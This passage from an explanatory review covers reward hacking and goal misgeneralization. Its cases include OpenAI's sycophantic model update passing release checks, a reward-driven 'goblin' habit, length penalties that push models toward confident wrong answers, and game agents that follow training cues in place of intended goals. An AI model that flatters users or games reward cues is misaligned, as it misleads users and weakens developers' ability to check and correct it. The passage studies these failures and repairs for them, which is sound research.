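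OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

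Suppose flattery loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery changes the total by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it. The weight on user ratings can therefore rise for a while without any obvious effect before training starts to encourage flattery.

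OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data that OpenAI had added to the training, so a model that had learned to collect approval would be expected to do well in the trial.

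The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's checks. It is weaker evidence about how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from retraining the model without them. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

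### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a reward. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Staff noticed the increase in November 2025 but were not especially alarmed.

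The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension through its use of language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. It was meant to reward a playful style, and creature words had become a cue for that style.

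OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But it found that during training, mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

It also described a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
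2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its training answers.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for the model to imitate.
5. The model becomes more likely to use the word.

The fourth step matters because imitation examples needn't contain any sign of the original reward or the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

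OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI instead added a written instruction to Codex, its coding assistant. The software developer Willison (2026) published the wording, which bans talk of six named creatures and any others unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

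OpenAI's account is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence that this reward caused the wider habit is less direct, because the company did not report training a comparable model without the reward. OpenAI also gave relative increases rather than the share of all responses that mentioned a goblin.

A controlled study inspired by the case makes the spread more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 small models, each to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested whether the habit appeared under other prompts. Models that learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" did so widely under other prompts, while the habit stayed largely confined to the training prompt when it was learned under some of the others. Across all four habits, the more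 a training prompt's internal representation resembled that of the model's default persona, the further the habit tended to spread (correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two model families).

The researchers also found that when a model was first trained on one habit under its default prompt, habits it later learned under other prompts spread further. This is relevant to OpenAI's models, which go through many stages of training. However, the goblin models in the study learned by imitating examples, not from a reward. The goblins themselves were mostly harmless, unlike emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training on bad behaviour.

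### Removing one cue can strengthen another

The obvious fix for a reward model that favours long answers is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using a recent reward model. They ran the training four times without a penalty and four times at each of two penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
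| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia. The model's stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

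When a fix makes one cue less rewarding, training can push the model towards another cue that the reward model also favours. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They explain that a length penalty, for example, discourages phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score answers without such phrases more highly.

That explanation fits the rise in confidence, but it doesn't fully account for the fall in accuracy. A model forced to be brief may also be unable to work towards an answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also involved only one small language model and one reward model.

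Sycophancy can be linked to length too. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could in principle favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a repair

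Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, called an *audit set*. They might check that it ranks the better answer first and that its scores no longer correlate with length. But a language model trained on the repaired model's scores may write answers unlike any in the audit set.

In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 per 100 tokens gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.5, which are exactly their qualities. If the audit set contains only answers like these, the repair looks perfect. Now suppose the reward model also gives a bonus of 1.2 for sounding certain, and there is a third possible answer, C, which is confidently wrong:

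| | Quality | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Answer C (100 tokens) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Training favoured B before the repair, but now favours C, the worst of the three. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to write each answer, the trained model writes C 88% of the time. If the starting model is instead 1,000 times less likely to write C than A or B, the trained model writes C less than 1% of the time and the repair succeeds, even though the reward model and the audit results are the same.

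Adding C to the audit set would expose this particular fault, but Lamparth and colleagues proved a more general result. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, the same repair and identical audit data, differing only in the starting model. The trained models ended up with four different outcomes:

| | Other unwanted cues unchanged | Another unwanted cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | Success | Success with a side effect |
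| **Quality falls** | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

No score calculated from the audit data alone can distinguish these cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer in the set, because the data don't show which answers the newly trained model will write.

To remedy this, developers can train one language model on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compare their answers. The change in quality determines which row of the table applies, and the change in other cues determines the column. Lamparth and colleagues proved that these two measurements are enough to identify the outcome. Developers can use less compute by skipping full training and instead having a model write many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. They recommend trying at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

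This procedure can rule out substitution only among the cues that developers choose to measure, and it can miss changes that leave a cue's average the same. It also requires some measure of true quality, which developers lacked when they turned to a reward model. Known answers can provide that measure for trivia questions, but not for advice about a family argument.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing such biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained model's answers but did not report what happened to the other cues. The researchers also retested one published method for removing length bias. Across a whole set of answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same question, four of the five reward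 models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of these the correlation was stronger than before the repair.

### Finding cues nobody has listed

The experiments so far tested features that researchers had already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose the features itself. The language model reads two answers and suggests why the reward model scored one higher, for example because that answer repeats more of the user's situation.

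To check each suggestion, the researchers add the suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass both checks. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' suggestions passed both checks 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. There is no known right answer to compare the findings with, as there is in audits of models with deliberately planted objectives.

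For one reward model, the researchers summarised the explanations as six suspicious preferences: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, going beyond the question, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The last two could be hard to fix, because a developer who penalised assertive wording might push a language model towards invented margins of error, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", which could also make an answer look more credible than it is.

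He and colleagues used the six preferences to write new training pairs in which the worse answer had one of the suspicious features. After retraining, the three reward models' scores on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, 70.2% to 78.7% and 76.9% to 78.0%. Much of the improvement came from more data of any kind, since the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the scores to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%. The tests used fixed sets of answers, so they do not establish how a language model trained with the retrained reward models would behave.

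## When an agent follows a cue, has it learned the wrong goal?

An agent that follows a cue can act in ways its designers never wanted, whereas a reward model that favours long answers only gives out scores. The best-known evidence comes from Langosco and colleagues, who adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically so that agents can't memorise them. In each game the reward was correct, but a cue accompanied the target in training. The researchers then changed the game so that the cue no longer accompanied the target.

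### Coins, cheese and keys

| Game | Intended goal | Situation in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Usually ran past the coin to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reach the yellow line | The only object was yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
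| Keys and chests | Open chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for getting the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, so it did not miss the coin for lack of capability.

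An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often, so the coin seems to have had some influence on it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

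A few conflict cases in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

The cheese maze was harder to fix in this way. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

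In the maze with a line, the 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so this counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

In the game keys and chests, opening a chest uses up one key, and only chests earn a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to get them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen.

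### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. An "agent" explanation assumes that the system is pursuing some reward. A "device" explanation assumes that it follows a fixed rule linking what it observes to what it does. Each explanation covers many possible rewards or rules, so the researchers average over them:

p(path | agent) = sum over rewards R of P(R) × P(path | pursuing R)

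p(path | device) = sum over rules d of P(d) × P(path | following d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation can estimate which reward the policy appears to pursue.

The researchers tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that headed efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered randomly until they met a memorised route. These are the intended answers, but the researchers had scripted the paths to imitate each kind of failure. They also let the devices observe only the kind of square directly ahead, so the alternatives did not include a device that knew its position.

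They did not do this calculation for CoinRun. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that it is hard to decide beforehand how probable each reward should be. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a wrong goal is therefore based on an informal judgement of its behaviour.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without these probabilities. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new situation but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal instead. This definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

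One of their examples is a game in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that touches the agent. The researchers trained agents on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In games of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed when they could have been collecting apples.

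Agents trained on 100-step games, which included time without monsters, did not have this problem. The behaviour of the 25-step agents fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, so neither goal describes it exactly.

Another example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Researchers gave it a prompt with ten worked examples, each evaluating an arithmetic expression with two unknown letters. In every example, the computer requested the value of each letter and then gave the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt told it to give the answer once all the values were known.

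Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. We would also expect the same needless question if Gopher were copying the form of the examples, in which a question always came before an answer.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. The examples show that it can happen, but not how often it happens in practice.

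### The same training, different preferences

Results from the maze with a line suggested that agents follow colour more than shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million games (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The researchers first noticed a problem with the original maze. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. So the apparent preference for gems could have arisen partly because they were easier to see. The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes in which an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other.

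The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined each network's starting weights and its training levels. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent in both tests, so the same training procedure had produced agents with different preferences.

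The researchers' explanation is that the agents don't see yellow as a single colour. A digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red channel or the green one. Against a black background, this determines what else it can see:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
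|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Invisible | Visible |
| Green | Invisible | Visible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the yellow gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. But if the same agent chooses between a green line and a yellow gem, it can see both and may go to the line because of the line's familiar shape.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents with a preference split about evenly between the two. An agent's preference between the lines, which indicates the channel it uses, accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The channel therefore explains much but not all of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred the green line to the red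 line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

A small experiment could miss rare preferences. In another set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

These results make it harder to say what goal an agent has learned. A description such as "it wants yellow things" may fit one test but not the next, because the agent is responding to a feature that people wouldn't think to name. A goal inferred from one agent may also be wrong for another that was trained the same way and got the same training score. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their mazes may have been too simple for agents to learn more general preferences. They expect more complex agents to have real preferences between colour and shape.

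### Goal or habit?

Researchers who say that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal are mainly making a claim about its behaviour. Shah and colleagues base their definition on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour by treating the system as if it had goals. On this view, the harm a competent agent can do is what matters, whatever is happening inside it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accordingly says that the CoinRun agent learned the goal of going to the end of the level, and uses this to illustrate a danger from much more capable systems.

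The opposing view is that "move right" is a habit, not a goal. The agent may just press the right button and jump when something is in the way. Calling this a goal suggests that the agent would look for another route if its usual one were blocked, and moving the coin doesn't test that.

Agents can learn habits that look purposeful. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrated this with a T-shaped maze that has a green exit and a purple exit. One exit earns the agent a point and the other loses it a point. A green or purple signal indicates which exit earns the point. The agent sees this signal only at the start, but can remember it.

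During training, the agents learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Once they did this reliably, they no longer needed to remember the signal, because their position showed which one they had seen. The researchers then added a patch of ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other. Their performance fell sharply because they could no longer choose the correct exit.

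In CoinRun, the researchers created the cue by always putting the coin at the end of the level, whereas in the T-maze, the agent's own behaviour made its position a cue. The agent had only lost track of which exit was correct, so it could go to the wrong one without having that exit as its goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) similarly defines habits as shortcuts that work only on the paths an agent usually takes.

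A wrong belief could also explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour. If it has learned that coins are always at the end of the level, it may run there because it is looking for the coin. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues for comparing an agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs as well as with the facts. A wrong goal and a wrong belief can produce the same path, so we need information about the agent's beliefs to tell them apart.

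Langosco and colleagues narrowed down the possibilities by replacing the wall at the end of a CoinRun level with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through it and kept moving right, so it was not trying to reach the wall.

The researchers also examined the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin did not change them significantly. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had therefore learned different cues, and neither had learned to value the coin. But the wall test can't show whether the agent had a goal of getting as far right as possible or a habit of pressing right.

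A detour could distinguish a habit of moving right from a goal of reaching the right-hand end. If the only route to the end began with a long stretch to the left, an agent with the habit would get stuck, while one with the goal would go left first. Researchers would also need to check that the agent can make such a detour to reach a coin, since otherwise a failure might only reflect a lack of ability.

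The maze with cheese comes closer to meeting this test. Each maze has a different layout, so no fixed sequence of moves would always reach the corner, and "go to the corner" describes the agent's behavior better. But the agent may still have learned to pick each move directly from the picture of the maze, without considering where that move would lead.

Evidence of planning would have to come from inside the network. If researchers changed the network's representation of the destination, an agent that used it to plan should take a suitable route to the new destination. Such evidence is at least possible for small networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

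A wrong goal is easier to identify in agents designed to generate explicit targets and then evaluate them. Even then, it is hard to separate completely from a lack of ability because, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, an agent that evaluates a target must understand whether and how it could reach it. For agents without explicit targets, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the broader concept of "internally-represented goals", which includes anything the network has implicitly learned that plays a similar role to a learned reward.

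*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, more sceptically, that behavioural tests depend on unclear definitions of goals and agents, and that internal tests assume a network stores its goals in a form researchers can find. An agent with no explicit internal goal might still show behaviour that looks goal-directed because of how it interacts with its environment.

The game experiments support the behavioural claim, but they don't show that an agent would overcome new obstacles to reach an unintended destination. Arguments about dangerous agents often depend on this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

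### Training on the worst cases

Developers can try to prevent these failures without deciding whether to call the cause a goal or a habit. But cases where the cue and the goal conflict may be too rare in training to have much effect. To address this, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the levels where the agents had the most room to improve, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

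An agent's *regret* on a level is the highest reward any policy could expect there, minus the reward the agent can expect. Suppose there are 1,000 mazes, with cheese in the corner of 990 and elsewhere in the other 10. Reaching the cheese earns 1 point. One policy always goes to the corner. Another goes to the cheese wherever it is, but has a 2% chance of getting lost in any maze:

| | Corner policy | Cheese policy |
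|---|---|---|
| Average reward, cheese in the corner | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Average reward, cheese elsewhere | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Average reward, all 1,000 mazes | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highest regret on any maze | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward, so it favours the corner policy. Even a perfect cheese policy would be ahead by only 0.01. *Minimax regret* training instead aims to make the highest regret as low as possible, which strongly favours the cheese policy, even if only one maze in a million has its cheese outside the corner.

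Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of each result. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average reward is slightly below the best possible. If the proportion of conflict levels is no larger than this shortfall, a policy that always follows the cue can count as good enough. The theorem shows that ordinary training could produce such a policy, but it doesn't show that it will.

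By contrast, if a policy's highest regret is within some small amount of the minimum, its average reward on any mixture of those levels is within the same amount of the best possible. This guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level.

To approximate minimax regret, the researchers used an automatic *adversary* that generates training levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and saves those with the highest regret. The agent trains on the saved levels, and the adversary updates its estimates as the agent improves. A more advanced adversary also edits saved levels to create similar ones. Neither adversary requires the researchers to identify the cue in advance.

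The adversary has to search for mazes with high regret rather than low reward. Some mazes are impossible because walls block the way to the cheese. An agent gets no reward in them, but its regret is zero because no policy could do better. When the researchers used an adversary that searched for low reward, about 80% of its saved cheese mazes were impossible in most training runs, and the agents didn't learn to solve even ordinary mazes.

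The researchers tested minimax regret training on three simple grid games: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed conflict cases in about 10% of levels to prevent misgeneralization in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. Training with the most advanced adversary, when it was given exact regret values, was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was a conflict case.

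Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In the dish maze, agents trained the ordinary way for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust to very rare conflict cases than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

The dish maze also tests availability in agents. In the main experiments, the agent's input included six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced this to one copy of each, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few conflict cases. The extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail, although they didn't make the dish a better guide to the cheese. They affected the regret-based methods much less.

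An adversary that only saves and replays levels can't use conflict cases it never encounters, and it works less well when they are very rare. An adversary that edits levels can overcome this if its edits can create conflict cases, for example by moving the cheese. With such edits, agents learned the intended behaviour even when the original training levels contained no conflict cases. But the designers must allow the relevant feature to vary, which is difficult if they haven't thought of it.

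Regret is also hard to estimate when nobody knows the best possible reward. In practice, the researchers substituted the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level. In keys and chests, an agent rarely does well on a conflict level by chance, so this method underestimated how much better the agent could do. With these estimates, training with the adversary that edited levels did worse than ordinary training.

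Some of the trained agents still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The method also relies on the designers' reward being correct in the rare situations where the cue and the goal conflict. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that finds those situations will train the agent to do the wrong thing in them.

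## Can training history predict which cue an agent will pursue?

Testing an agent on conflict cases can reveal which cue it follows, but only after developers have trained it and thought of the right test. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's choices from the list of goals it had trained on.

### Coloured shapes in a maze

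Their agents searched mazes of 8 by 8 squares for an object such as a red cross. They earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The 12 possible goals combined a color (red, blue or black) with a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Every agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and most then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. The first set had 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an extra object that earned no points.

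The researchers then put each of the 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if any. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. That made 276 possible pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times.

The first set of agents had only seen one object at a time, so nothing had taught them how to choose between two. To check whether they chose erratically, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and turned differences between scores into probabilities, with the kind of formula used in reward models. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

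The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would usually prefer crosses to diamonds. But the 89.7% doesn't measure how well training history predicts behaviour, because the researchers fitted the scores to each agent's own choices.

### What the agents carried over

Some features influenced an agent's preferences more than others. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the agents with one stage of training, shape tended to matter more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The maze walls were also black, so black was a poor cue for finding objects.

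An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, though neither feature brought any reward in the second stage.

When a new goal shared a feature with an earlier one, the agents learned less about the new goal. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red grew instead. It could already find the new goal by colour, so it had little need to learn the shape. This resembles gradient starvation, but it happens across two stages of training. Reversing the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they didn't.

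### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these effects. Each agent's network has 4.8 million weights, but the method describes the agent with just ten numbers, one for every colour and shape. These numbers are the *latent values*, w. A grid of numbers called the *saliency matrix*, S, converts them into the value the agent places on each feature. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape:

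value of an object = φ · Sw

Here φ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the object has. If an object with value v is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v).

The method simulates training by changing w so that the agent reaches its goal more often. It also includes a bonus for randomness, whose strength is τ, so the goal's value stops growing when it reaches 1/τ. If a stage has no distractor and lasts long enough, its effect is:

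new w = old w + (1/τ − goal's current value) × Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The list Sᵀφ gives the direction in which w moves, and ‖Sᵀφ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a plane, or its equivalent in ten dimensions. Training *projects* w onto this plane, meaning that it moves w to the plane's nearest point. A second stage of training then projects the result onto a second plane.

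For example, an agent might have just two latent values, one for red and one for the cross shape, with S = diag(1, 2), so S multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 2. Both values start at 0, and 1/τ is 4. For a red cross, Sᵀφ is (1, 2) and the squares of its entries add up to 5, so w becomes 4 × (1, 2) / 5, or (0.8, 1.6). Multiplying by S gives red a value of 0.8 and the cross shape a value of 3.2, which add up to 4 as required.

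If this agent is offered a red ring and a blue cross, and blue and the ring shape have no value to it, the values of the two objects differ by 2.4. When it reaches one of them, it therefore reaches the blue cross about 92% of the time. Shape has only twice the saliency of colour but four times the value, because S affects both how fast the agent learns a feature and how much that feature then counts. For the same reason, a cue three times as large counted nine times as much in the earlier logistic regression example.

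The same arithmetic reproduces the effects of a second stage. Add blue as a third feature, with the same saliency as red:

| Training | Value of red | Value of blue | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Blue cross only | 0 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 0.80 | 0.16 | 3.84 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 0.16 | 0.80 | 3.84 |

When the second stage begins, the cross shape already provides 3.2 of the 4 points, so only 0.8 is left to learn, and the new colour gets a fifth of that. The first colour keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. An agent that trained on a red cross and then a blue one would therefore choose a red ring over a blue ring about 65% of the time, even though its latest goal was blue. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 theory that explains blocking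 in animals.

The researchers estimated S, τ and the starting value of w by adjusting them until the simulated choices matched those of the real agents as closely as possible. The fit used 57 parameters, shared by all the agents. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. They match the observation that red mattered less than the cross shape but more than the diamond shape. S can also represent confusion between features. In the fitted version, training on a diamond makes circles more attractive and rings less so.

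### Predicting unfamiliar training histories

To test the method, the researchers fitted it to some agents and predicted the choices of others. The table gives the average error, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

| Method | A random quarter of training histories held out | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted to agents without distractors, tested on agents with them |
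|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second test is the most impressive, because it was the first time the method was applied to agents with two stages of training. Predictions based on only the last stage had large errors, which confirms that earlier training still affected the agents.

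When the researchers fitted the method to all 298 agents, the error was 0.151. A model that simply adds a value for colour to a value for shape could not get below 0.125, even with values fitted directly to each agent's choices. The method therefore achieved about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that was possible for such a model.

In the same fit, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when the researchers excluded runs that reached neither object. The 79.0% is the fairer comparison with the 89.7% from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Training history helped predict which object an agent would prefer, but less than observing the agent's choices did.

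The method barely captured the effects of the order of training stages. Ignoring order made the predictions only slightly worse in most tests, although reversing the stages clearly changed some agents. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for little of the overall variation in preferences and that their model may not yet represent order properly.

They also trained only one agent on each history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found that changing the random seed could change an agent's preference, so some differences between individual agents may be due to chance. Averages over many agents are more reliable than single examples such as the red diamond followed by the red cross. All the agents used the same kind of network and the same training algorithm, and were trained in the same kind of maze.

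### Why shape won this time

Earlier studies found a preference for colour over shape. In the maze built by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that trained on a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, and the classifiers tested by Scimeca and colleagues relied mostly on colour. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their convolutional networks. But the earlier maze agents also used convolutional networks, as did one of the three types of classifier.

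Two studies found a bias towards shape, but the networks had acquired it through training, so the studies don't show that convolutional networks prefer shape whatever they train on. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) studied networks that had already learned to recognise objects. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), Feinman and Lake found that simple networks developed a shape bias after as few as three examples of each of four kinds of object. They also describe an earlier network that learned to use shape for solid objects and material for non-solid ones.

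Differences in availability are a more likely explanation. In the original maze, the game shrank the image so much that the objects still visible were only one to four coloured pixels, which left almost no shape to recognise. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square, always the same way up, so a network could recognise a cross by matching a fixed pattern. The classifiers had to recognise shapes at many positions and angles, which made shape harder to use.

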